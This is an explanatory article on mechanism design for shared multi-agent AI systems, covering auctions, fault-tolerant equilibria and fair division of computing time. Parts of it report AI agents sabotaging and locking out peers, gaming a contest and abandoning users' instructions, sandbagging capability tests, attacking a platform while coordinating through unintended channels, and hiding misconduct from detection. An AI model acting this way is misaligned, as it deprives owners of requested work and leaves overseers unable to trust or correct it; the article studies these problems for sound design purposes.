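# Mechanism design for multi-agent systems with self-interested or misaligned members

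## What mechanism design is and what it is meant to prevent

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for a shared system whose members have their own goals and know things the rule-maker does not. It starts with the result the system should produce and looks for rules under which members pursuing their own goals will produce it. Most game theory instead takes the rules as given and works out how players will behave. Economists developed the theory for auctions, taxes and public works. It is now also relevant to systems in which several AI agents share resources and make decisions together. These agents are programs, usually built on language models, that plan and act with little supervision.

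In a multi-agent system, a mechanism is the set of rules that turn members' reports and actions into allocations, decisions, rewards and penalties. The designer sets those rules and wants the system to serve its stated purpose. Members are the agents in the system, usually AI systems. Self-interested members follow the rules only as far as the rules serve their own or their owners' goals. Misaligned members are harder to handle because their goals differ from the designer's in ways the designer does not know.

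### Nine agents and one pool of computing time

In an invented example, nine AI agents work on a software project for five owners. Owner A has three agents, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. The agents share 100 GPU-hours a day (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one processor that runs AI workloads). They also write to a shared code repository and vote on which changes to merge into it. Five of the agents run on the same underlying model. These five hold a majority of the votes and work for at least two owners, since no owner has more than three agents.

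This system can go wrong even if no agent breaks a rule. Suppose the scheduler divides the hours in proportion to stated need, and every agent actually needs 20. If all nine report honestly, each gets about 11 hours, and owner A's three agents get about 33 in total. If A's agents each claim 60 instead, they get 20 hours each, or 60 in total, and the other six agents get fewer than 7 each.

If A can keep this up, it has captured the resource. Capture means that one member or group gains lasting control of resources or decisions beyond what the rules intend. An agent that gets most of the hours for a week because its task is urgent has not captured them, because its control is temporary and the rules are meant to send hours where they are most useful.

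A and B can capture decisions because together they have five of the nine votes. Under simple majority, they can merge whatever they like over everyone else's objections, indefinitely. Capturing decisions can also lead to capturing hours. If the repository contains the scheduler's code, a bloc that controls the merges can rewrite the rule that divides the hours.

### Private information, strategy and equilibrium

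The scheduler has to ask each agent how many hours it needs, because the agent has this information and the designer does not. Economists call a member's private information its type. A strategy is a plan for what to report or do given that type, and it may include lying. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), an introduction for the general public, defines an equilibrium as a set of messages, one from each member, such that every member's message maximises its own expected payoff given what the others send. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium under the proportional rule, because any agent can gain hours by inflating its claim. Soon all of them inflate their claims, and the scheduler can no longer learn anything from the reports.

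A mechanism is incentive compatible if each member does best by reporting truthfully and acting as asked. Economists use the stronger term "strategyproof" if truth is a member's best report whatever the others do. The difference is easiest to see in an auction.

### A second-price auction for one block of GPU time

Suppose the designer sells one block of GPU time each morning for credits, an internal currency that members can also spend on other things. Three agents want the block, which is worth 9 credits to D's agent, 7 to one of B's agents and 4 to E's. Each submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the block and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this format in 1961.

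If all three bid their true values, D's agent wins, pays 7 and comes out 2 credits ahead. It can't do better by lying. A bid of 7.50 or 50 would still win at a price of 7, because the price comes from another agent's bid, and a bid of 6 would lose the block and the 2-credit gain. B's agent can't gain by lying either, because it would have to bid above 9 to win, and would then pay 9 for something worth 7 to it.

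In general, if a bidder values the item at *v* and the highest rival bid is *h*, winning yields *v* − *h* and losing yields nothing. The bidder therefore wants to win exactly when *v* is greater than *h*, which is when a bid of *v* wins. Bidding above *v* changes the result only when *h* lies between *v* and the bid, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding below *v* changes the result only when *h* lies between the bid and *v*, and then the bidder loses an item it could have won at a profit. The argument does not depend on the rivals being honest, sensible or predictable, so the auction is strategyproof.

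It depends on the bidder acting alone and caring only about value minus price. If B's agent agrees to stay out, D's agent pays 4 instead of 7. An agent that wants D's owner to run out of credits might bid 8.90 for a block it has no use for. Designers must therefore also ask what members respond to and whether some may behave arbitrarily.

If the winner instead pays its own bid, a truthful bid of 9 earns D's agent nothing. It has to bid less to gain anything, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid. Suppose every bidder believes that its rivals' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With three bidders, there is an equilibrium in which each bids two-thirds of its value, so the bids are 6, about 4.67 and about 2.67. D's agent still wins, so the block still goes to the agent that values it most. But this result depends on what the bidders expect of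 each other. If B's agent misjudges the competition and bids 6.50, it wins the block even though D's agent values it more.

In this weaker kind of solution, which economists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each member does best on average, given its beliefs about the others and given that they play their parts too. Designers settle for it because strategyproofness is often unobtainable. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when participants in a standard exchange economy have private information, no strategyproof mechanism can be fully efficient without leaving someone worse off for joining. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) then showed that in quite general settings with three or more possible outcomes, the only strategyproof rule is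 dictatorship, under which one pre-selected member always gets its favourite. This is a serious problem for a designer worried about capture, because a dictatorship lets one member control the outcome.

The theorem does not apply to the second-price auction, which assumes that everyone values credits in the same simple way, or to a yes-or-no vote on a merge, which has only two outcomes. Where no such exception applies, the designer has to rely on assumptions about members' beliefs. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, points out that a mechanism that is incentive compatible under one set of probabilities may not be under another. A designer who does not know a misaligned member's goal probably does not know its beliefs either. A strategyproof rule, where one exists, is therefore worth some loss of efficiency.

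### The revelation principle

A designer could try an unlimited number of mechanisms, such as multi-round auctions, bargaining protocols, queues and deposits. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. In a direct mechanism, each member simply reports its private information to a centre, which computes the outcome. The principle is that any outcome that some mechanism reaches in equilibrium is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

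The pay-your-own-bid auction shows why. Replace it with a centre that asks each agent for its value and then bids two-thirds of that figure on the agent's behalf. If D's agent reports 9, the centre bids 6, which is what the agent would have bid for itself. If it reports 6, the centre bids 4, and the agent could have bid 4 in the original auction but had already found 6 to be better. Lying gains it nothing, and the block goes to the same agent at the same price. Nothing here is special to auctions. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, put the version for strategyproof mechanisms in one line. If a member of type *tᵢ* would have played *aᵢ(tᵢ)* in the old mechanism, whose outcome function is *o*, then the new mechanism asks for the types and computes

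*o\*(t₁, …, tₙ) = o(a₁(t₁), …, aₙ(tₙ))*,

with payments carried over in the same way. In effect the centre does the members' strategising for them.

To find the best mechanism for a goal, a designer therefore needs to search only truthful direct mechanisms, and can then translate the best one into something more practical. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches the goal, no mechanism does.

*Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives an example in which Erika owns a piano worth *x* to her and *y* to Peter. Neither knows the other's value, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering slightly less than it is worth to him. In the best equilibrium, they trade only when *y* exceeds *x* by at least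 1/4. Seven in every sixteen mutually beneficial trades therefore fail to happen, though these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no truthful direct mechanism with voluntary participation realises every gain from trade. By the revelation principle, no other mechanism does either. They also showed that in cases like Erika and Peter's, no mechanism does better than the best equilibrium of the simple procedure the two already have. Two agents trading GPU-hours for credits under the same conditions would face the same limit.

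The principle does not settle which equilibrium members will play, and they can get stuck in a bad one even if the mechanism also has a good one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Eric Maskin (1977) with the first general method for designing rules whose equilibria are all good. A direct mechanism also requires every member to give its private information to one centre and trust that centre to apply the rule as announced, which matters more when capture is a concern. In the second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer who reads the sealed bids could add a fake bid of 8.99 and take nearly all of D's profit.

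### From economics to software agents

In 1960, Hurwicz introduced the idea of a mechanism as a message system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of them. When he introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, he meant the strict version, now usually called strategyproofness, but later economists broadened the term. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Maskin and Myerson.

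In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) imagined programs spread across many machines and serving "different owners pursuing different goals". The programs would buy processor time and storage from whoever owned the hardware, and pass the cost on to whoever used their services. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), treated processor scheduling as an auction, a precursor of the morning sale of GPU time. Two of the differences they noted between software and human markets still matter. A computer system can make it impossible to break a rule, whereas a legal system can only penalise violations. Specialised software workers can also multiply almost instantly by copying, which causes problems for any rule that gives each member one share or one vote.

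Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied game theory to negotiation between automated agents in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Ghoroghi explains that they chose the title because the designer designs only the rules, not the negotiators. Nisan and Ronen then brought mechanism design into the theory of algorithms. Designers of network protocols had assumed that participating computers would do as instructed, apart from a few faulty or malicious ones. Nisan and Ronen argued that on the Internet it is more reasonable to expect each computer to manipulate the protocol for its owner's benefit. They defined each agent's utility as its payment plus the value it places on the outcome, and sought algorithms that still produce good results when every agent maximises that sum.

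Nisan and Ronen treat the computer as serving its owner's self-interest. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, also allow that the agent may have a goal its owner never gave it. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may want something else. The agency loss is the shortfall between what the principal wanted and what it gets. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems in which one language model assigns work to others have this problem. Each sub-agent sees its own prompt, tools and intermediate results, and the supervisor cannot easily inspect them all.

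Economists divide the resulting problems into hidden information, where an agent misrepresents what it is before the principal relies on it, and hidden action, where the agent does something unobserved afterwards. Rauba and colleagues apply both concepts to scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. Hidden information covers an agent that behaves well to win trust it will later abuse, and hidden action covers one that is already secretly working against its principal.

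The paper argues that better monitoring will not make the problem go away, because close monitoring would take so many resources that there would be no reason to delegate. That seems right when checking work takes about as many resources as doing it, but it is much less clear for tasks whose results are easy to verify. The paper also concedes that it is uncertain what would count as a contract with a language model. It is a position paper that tests no mechanism, and some of its evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulated settings.

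### Four ideas for blocking capture

Rauba and colleagues distinguish decision rules, which limit what can happen, from transfer rules, which pay or penalise members. In their illustration of a transfer rule, a mine-owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one-third to two-thirds. A $100 bonus, paid only for the larger find, raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money. With a misaligned member, the designer does not know what bonus, if any, would have the same effect. Decision rules are more reliable, provided the system enforces them, because they do not depend on what the member wants. For example, the system can prevent an agent from merging code alone, whatever its goals.

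Four design ideas use such limits, along with rewards where rewards help. Plural trust means that the outcome does not depend on any one member, owner or model being trustworthy. The term is a descriptive label for methods from several fields, not an established theory. Plural trust prevents decisions from being captured by a single owner's agents, or by one flaw common to the five agents that run on the same model.

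In revocable delegation, one party gives another authority for a stated scope and time, and can withdraw it without the other's consent. If the owners let one of A's agents run the scheduler for a week, the power to withdraw that authority prevents the agent from gaining permanent control of the GPU-hours.

In oversight, a human or AI overseer inspects members and can approve, restrict, reward or punish them. This stops members from capturing resources through hidden action, such as when an agent honestly reports the hours it needs and then spends them on its owner's private jobs.

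Preserved dissent is a set of rules for recording minority objections, passing them to whoever decides, and defining what effect they have. It stops a standing majority from capturing decisions. Without it, five members could repeatedly outvote the other four and merge changes, and nobody outside the vote would hear the objections.

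## State how members may deviate and what they respond to

Any guarantee about a shared system rests on assumptions about what its members might do. A designer who promises that no owner can capture the repository, for example, is assuming something about how many agents may break the rules, which of them may act together and what they want. It is better to write these assumptions down before choosing rules, because a rule that works against one selfish agent may fail against three agents with one owner, or against one agent that does not mind losing.

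### Obedient, self-interested and arbitrary members

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems have traditionally classified computers as correct or faulty. A faulty computer may do anything, including crash, send false messages or harm itself. Engineers call this an arbitrary or Byzantine fault, and design systems that keep working as long as the faulty members stay below a fixed fraction of the total. Game theorists have traditionally assumed instead that every member pursues its own interest.

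In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues argued that neither assumption suits a service that runs on many owners' computers. Every computer may turn out to be faulty if every owner can gain by cheating, so the designer cannot credibly assume a limit on the number of faults. But if the design allows only for self-interest, one broken machine may disrupt the whole service.

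The BAR model (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) has three classes of member. Altruistic members follow the protocol exactly, even when they would gain by deviating. Rational members have a utility function the designer knows, and they deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit. Byzantine members may deviate in any way and for any reason. They may be broken, compromised, or pursuing a goal the designer did not anticipate, such as harming other users. A misaligned member therefore belongs in the Byzantine class, even if it calculates carefully.

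Training an AI agent to follow instructions does not put it in the altruistic class, because it follows its owner's instructions, which may conflict with the rules of the shared system. Aiyer and colleagues did not rely on altruists. They assumed that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* members are Byzantine and that the rest are rational. They also assumed that rational members do not collude, and they classed any that do as Byzantine. Owner A's three agents have a strong reason to collude, and they would count as Byzantine if they did.

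A protocol for rational members can either make exact compliance their best choice or let them take shortcuts and still meet its guarantees. The second option is weaker but often enough. If a scheduler still gives every agent its guaranteed minimum share, it may not matter that some agents pad their requests by an hour.

### Equilibria that withstand faults and coalitions

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each member's action is best if all the others play their equilibrium actions. A member that suspects some of the others are faulty may therefore prefer to deviate. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) defines an equilibrium for this case. In a *k*-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, no non-faulty member gains by deviating as long as at most *k* members are faulty and the rest comply, whichever members are faulty and whatever they do. With *k* = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.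 With *k* = *n* − 1 every member's action must be best whatever all the others do, which is the standard that a strategyproof rule meets.

Eliaz's faulty members may be mistaken, malicious or in a minority whose preferences nobody else knows. They may also want something the mechanism does not offer. His example is an Israeli election in which, by his account, Arab citizens preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. An agent that bids for GPU time it does not need, in order to use up a rival's credits, is faulty in the same sense.

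He also proved that a designer can obtain the intended outcomes despite such members if the choice rule meets two technical conditions, there are at least three members, and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1. This means that all the faulty members plus one non-faulty member must make up less than half the group, so nine agents could include up to three faulty ones. The theorem assumes that members know each other's preferences, which is unlikely among agents that work for competing owners.

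Eliaz's equilibrium allows for deviations by one non-faulty member at a time. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, added coalitions. Let *s* be the strategies that the designer recommends, and *uᵢ(s)* member *i*'s expected payoff if everyone follows them. Write *uᵢ(s; C→d)* for its payoff if a group *C* switches to some other plan *d* while everyone else complies. The strategies are *k*-resilient if

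*uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s; C→d)*

for every group *C* of at most *k* members, every plan *d* and every *i* in *C*. No member of a small enough coalition can gain, even if the whole coalition deviates.

Resilience protects against groups that deviate for gain. Immunity protects bystanders from members that deviate for any reason. The strategies are *t*-immune if

*uᵢ(s; T→e) ≥ uᵢ(s)*

for every group *T* of at most *t* members, every plan *e* and every *i* outside *T*. As *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) explains, this must hold even if the members of *T* share their private information.

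A (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium is *t*-immune and also satisfies

*uᵢ(s; T→e) ≥ uᵢ(s; T→e, C→d)*

for all such groups *C* and *T* with no member in common, and every *i* in *C*. A coalition of up to *k* members then gains nothing by deviating, even if it knows who the *t* arbitrary members are and what they will do.

The morning auction meets some of these conditions but not others. Because it is strategyproof, no bidder can gain by lying, whatever the others bid, so truthful bidding is a fault-tolerant equilibrium for every *k*. But the auction is not 2-resilient, because D's agent pays less if B's agent agrees to stay out. It is not 1-immune either, because a spiteful bid of 8.90 from E's agent would cut D's profit from 2 credits to 0.10.

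B's agent gains nothing by staying out unless D's agent gives it something in return. The pact still breaks 2-resilience as defined in 2006, because only one member has to gain. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, a later survey (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011), uses a weaker definition that counts a deviation only if every member of the coalition gains. The stricter 2006 definition suits a system with owners, because owner A can order two of its agents to give up hours to benefit the third.

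An arrangement can also be stable against every coalition and still fail because one member acts irrationally. In an example from the 2011 survey, every player gets 2 if they all stay to bargain. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a single irrational departure leaves everyone else with 0.

Full robustness is sometimes impossible. The survey gives a short proof for systems in which sending a message lowers the sender's utility. Suppose that a useful protocol is (1,1)-robust, so no member gains by deviating, whatever one faulty member does. Suppose also that member *i* sends the first message, to member *j*, and that *j* is faulty and never communicates with anyone. Member *i* would then gain by not sending the message, which contradicts (1,1)-robustness. The argument holds for any number of members, and it would apply to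 agents whose messages use up their GPU time.

Designers can avoid this result by assuming more about the members or promising less. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members plan for the worst and treat any extra risk of failure as unacceptable. The survey describes a streaming system whose designers guaranteed only that no rational member could gain more than 10% by deviating. Designers can also prepare for particular kinds of odd behaviour. In systems with an internal currency, some members hoard money and others work for nothing. A designer who issues credits for GPU time should expect some members to hoard them.

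### Counting faults by agent, owner and model

All of these limits depend on what the designer counts as one member. The table applies the limits from Aiyer and colleagues and from Eliaz to the running example, assuming that the four agents that don't use the shared model each run on a different model.

| Unit | Number of units | Limit from (*n* − 2)/3 | Limit from *k* < *n*/2 − 1 | Faults if owner A's agents collude | Faults if the shared model fails |
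|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Owner | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Model | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

If the designer counts agents, owner A alone exceeds the first limit, and a flaw in the shared model exceeds both limits. If the designer counts owners, A counts as one, provided the rules treat each owner as one participant, but a flaw in the shared model still affects at least two owners. If the designer counts models, the shared flaw counts as one, but A's agents may run on as many as three models.

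A designer who wants to do without a trusted centre faces similar limits. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides, lists conditions under which members can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages. If the designer doesn't know the members' utilities, *n* must exceed 3*k* + 3*t*, so nine agents can tolerate a total of two colluding or arbitrary members. If the designer knows the utilities and the members can punish deviators, *n* need only exceed 2*k* + 3*t*, so nine agents can tolerate A's coalition of three if no other agent is faulty. With a broadcast channel and an approximate guarantee, the condition is *n* > 2*k* + 2*t*, so they can tolerate A's coalition and one arbitrary agent.

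The case for counting by model rests on evidence that copies of a model behave alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave a branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in these tests, expects more variety in practice because agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

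Instances can also influence each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The agents coordinated through channels not intended for that purpose, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off monitoring and was using models with reduced refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave this way. It is still a reason not to treat instances of one model as independent.

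For the nine agents, a list of the groups that may deviate is more useful than a single number of deviators. The designer might assume that all the agents of any one owner may collude for gain, or that all the agents on any one model may behave arbitrarily, but not both at once. The designer would also assume that every other agent complies unless it would gain by deviating. Each proposed rule can then be tested against each group. Simple majority voting fails this test because the five agents on the shared model can outvote the other four.

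### Hostile behaviour from ordinary instructions

Members can behave like saboteurs without wanting to harm anyone. Anthropic tested this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each episode, it gave three instances of one Claude model four hours to rewrite the same piece of server software in a new programming language, and assigned each instance a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

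Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work, sabotaged the others' work, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed to a resolution. Some conflicts never ended.

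Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, while 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, though, one agent first locked out the others and later reversed this. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losers abandoned their users' instructions. A truce can therefore give one member an unfair advantage and leave the other members' owners without the work they asked for.

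The rates may not carry over to a system whose members know about each other and run on different models. But ordinary instructions could cause the same kind of conflict, for example if owner B told its agents to move the shared repository to one language and owner C chose another. All four agents would be doing what their owners asked, yet the designer could find their behaviour hard to tell from Byzantine faults. The number of faults to plan for therefore depends on the agents' current instructions as well as on the agents themselves.

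### What a reward or penalty means to an AI agent

The rational class is useful only if the designer knows what its members respond to. A person who pays a fine has less money for other things. A reward or penalty could affect an AI agent through its training, what the system lets it do, or its owner.

In training, a reward makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it. This can be effective, but it changes later behaviour instead of giving the agent something to spend. It is also usually unavailable to the designer of a shared system. The designer of the GPU pool, for example, does not train the five owners' models.

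The designer controls access and budgets. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) represents training rewards and permissions with the same term. In its model, an agent that takes action *a* when the state of the world is *θ* receives *u(a, θ) + R(x, a, θ)*, where *u* is the agent's own preference, *x* is its earlier report and *R* is the designer's reward. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition. In practice, though, a cut in GPU-hours, unlike an enforced prohibition, deters only an agent that has a use for the hours.

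Liability influences an agent through its owner. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish sanctions inside the system, such as denial of service, from external ones, such as fines and contractual penalties for the owners of misbehaving machines. External sanctions do not depend on the agent caring about money, since the owner does, but they require the system to link every member to a real person or organisation. The owner must also be able to notice the misbehaviour and correct it, and by then the harm may already have happened. Aiyer and colleagues allowed for external sanctions, but their safety guarantees do not depend on them.

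All of this, except enforced prohibitions and owner liability, faces the objection that nobody knows what an AI system prefers, or whether it has stable preferences at all. The miner in the example from Rauba and colleagues, by contrast, wanted money. Developers train models first to predict text and then adjust them in complicated ways, and the preferences that researchers measure can change with the wording of a prompt.

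Bergemann and colleagues reply that "AI preferences" can have three meanings. Literally, they are whatever training has reinforced. Metaphorically, they are a compact description of consistent choices, with no claim about what happens inside the model. To support this reading, the paper cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard consistency tests, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models made more consistent pairwise choices. Normatively, preferences are a standard that strong agents should come to meet, because competitors in a market could exploit an agent with incoherent choices. Bergemann and colleagues accept that preferences may depend on the prompt and say their results can apply to an agent with a given prompt. They also treat the preferences as unknown and include them in the private information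 that a mechanism has to deal with.

The metaphorical reading is enough for mechanism design if an agent's choices stay consistent in the situations that matter. However, a fine may not stop an agent in the middle of a task, even if the agent chooses consistently between described options. And if preferences depend on the prompt, a designer who cannot see the other owners' prompts still lacks the most important information.

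There is more direct evidence that models respond to some consequences. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models learned that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a skill, and then deliberately did worse. They add that incentives can matter even if an agent doesn't understand them. If developers retrain or remove models whenever they detect misconduct, the remaining models may be those whose misconduct escapes detection. This is a good reason to expect agents to adapt to penalties, but they may do so by hiding the behaviour rather than stopping it.

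### Hiding a capability

Any agent can claim to need 60 GPU-hours, but only an agent with the necessary skill can pass a hard coding test. A skilled agent can also fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In Bergemann and colleagues' theory, agents can hide capabilities but not fake them, so an agent can pose as another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can pass.

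In their example, the best action is a number *θ*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer loses (*a* − *θ*)² when the agent takes action *a*. The agent observes *θ* but prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and cannot take an action above its capability *c*. After a test, the designer sets a cap on the agent's actions. If the designer knew both *b* and *c*, the best cap would be the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*, so more biased agents would get tighter caps.

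Suppose stronger agents are more biased. An agent with capability 0.6 has a bias of 0.1, and an agent with capability 1 has a bias of 0.5. The ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.5, so the stronger agent can raise its cap from 0.5 to 0.6 by scoring only 0.6 on the test. Now suppose the weaker agent's bias is 0.3 and the stronger one's is 0.1, which makes the ideal caps 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger agent then has no reason to hide its capability, and the weaker one cannot score high enough to get the higher cap.

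Agents gain from sandbagging only if a lower score brings a looser cap, so to prevent it the designer must never tighten the cap as demonstrated capability rises. If bias falls as capability rises, the designer does as well under this rule as if it had known everything from the start. If bias rises with capability, testing does not help, and the best available policy is one cap for everyone. This is a problem for designers who want the tightest caps on the most capable agents, because those agents have the most to gain from a poor score.

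The result assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which may not be true when members are misaligned. The asymmetry also does not extend to alignment, since an agent can pretend to share the designer's goals. For skills, it holds only if each agent takes the test alone, because one of A's weaker agents could otherwise pass with help from a stronger one. The designer therefore has to test the agents where they cannot communicate.

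## Divide shared resources among members who may misstate their needs

Agents with no rule for sharing can exhaust a resource even if none of them intends harm. In one experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs through, they flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

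Economists call this situation open access. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) defines it as one in which no one owns or regulates the resource and each user draws on it whenever that is privately beneficial. An agent loses almost nothing by sending one more request, but the request slightly delays everyone else, so every agent keeps sending them. A designer can impose a rule or let the members work out their own.

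### Leaving members to agree among themselves

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource by talking to each other. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents that run on the same model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

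The group can safely catch half the stock each month, because the other half doubles. With a full lake, that is 10 tons each. If all five take 15, 25 tons remain, which double to 50, and they empty the lake if they try to take 15 each again the next month. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the models never kept it going that long. They attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

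But these agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the total catch nearly halved. In some runs the other four persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they could not force it to.

These results date from 2024, and later models have done better in some respects. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports on a variant of GovSim in which agents can die. In one version, groups of Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average and groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents 10.2, but Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted only 2.8. With each of the eight models tested, fewer than two agents per group survived on average. The game differs too much from the 2024 one for a direct comparison, and none of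 the eight models is among the strongest of 2026. Still, it would be unwise to assume that newer agents will share well without a rule.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to extract. The five owners of the nine agents here are in unequal positions, since A has three agents and D has one. Unused GPU-hours are also lost, unlike uncaught fish in GovSim, so a rule for the pool has to prevent waste as well as overuse.

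### Fixed quotas

The simplest rule gives each owner 20 of the 100 hours every day. Owners don't report their needs, so nobody can gain by lying about them.

The quotas can waste hours. Suppose that on one day A could use 60 hours, C 25, B 15, E 10 and D 5. Under the quotas, A and C use 20 each, and the others use the 30 they need in total. The remaining 30 hours go unused, even though A is 40 hours short and C is 5 short. A quota of about 11 hours per agent would also reward an owner for adding agents.

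Quotas can also encourage members to disguise their work. In the slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a cloud provider with separate quotas for two kinds of processing. Some users found that one quota was low and disguised that work as the other kind. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, and users ran pointless work to reach the target. A minimum-use requirement may therefore lead users to fill idle time with useless work, which is harder to detect than idle machines.

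### Fair shares of one resource

Max-min fairness keeps the equal shares but redistributes what members don't need. The scheduler offers each owner 20 hours, takes back any hours an owner has not asked for, and divides them equally among those who want more. On the same day, B, D and E leave 30 hours unclaimed, enough for A and C to have 35 each. C needs only 25, so A gets 45 and no hour is idle.

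Unlike the proportional rule, under which all nine agents inflated their claims, this rule gives owners no reason to exaggerate. If A claims 90 hours instead of 60, it still gets 45. If C claims 60, it gets 35 but can't use ten of them. An agent that asks for too little only loses hours. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and it guarantees an equal share to every agent that needs one. Ghodsi and colleagues call it the only "reasonable" rule with both properties.

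The method's drawback is that it ignores what the hours are worth. A's last hour may go to an experiment of little interest while C has an urgent repair to finish. The scheduler cannot fix this by asking which jobs are urgent, because every owner would say its own were. The method also starts afresh each day, so an owner that has used little for a month gets no extra hours when it has a deadline.

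### Dominant resource fairness

Jobs need memory as well as processors, in proportions that vary from job to job. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. A member's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) gives all members equal shares of their own dominant resources and makes those shares as large as possible.

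Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, work through the original example, in which two agents share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first agent's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of the second agent's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is CPUs. If the first agent runs *y* tasks and the second runs *z*, DRF makes *y* and *z* as large as possible subject to

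*y + 3z ≤ 9* (CPUs),

*4y + z ≤ 18* (memory),

*2y/9 = z/3* (equal dominant shares).

The last condition gives *z* = 2*y*/3. The CPU limit then becomes 3*y* ≤ 9, so *y* is at most 3, while the memory limit allows *y* up to about 3.86. The first agent runs three tasks on 3 CPUs and 12 GB, and the second runs two on 6 CPUs and 2 GB. Each gets two-thirds of its dominant resource, and 4 GB of memory is left over.

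For any number of members, let *dᵢᵣ* be member *i*'s demand for resource *r*, measured as a share of total supply and divided by its demand for its dominant resource measured in the same way. Everyone's dominant share is then

*x = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ dᵢᵣ*.

In the example, the sums are 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for CPUs and 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 for memory, so *x* is 2/3.

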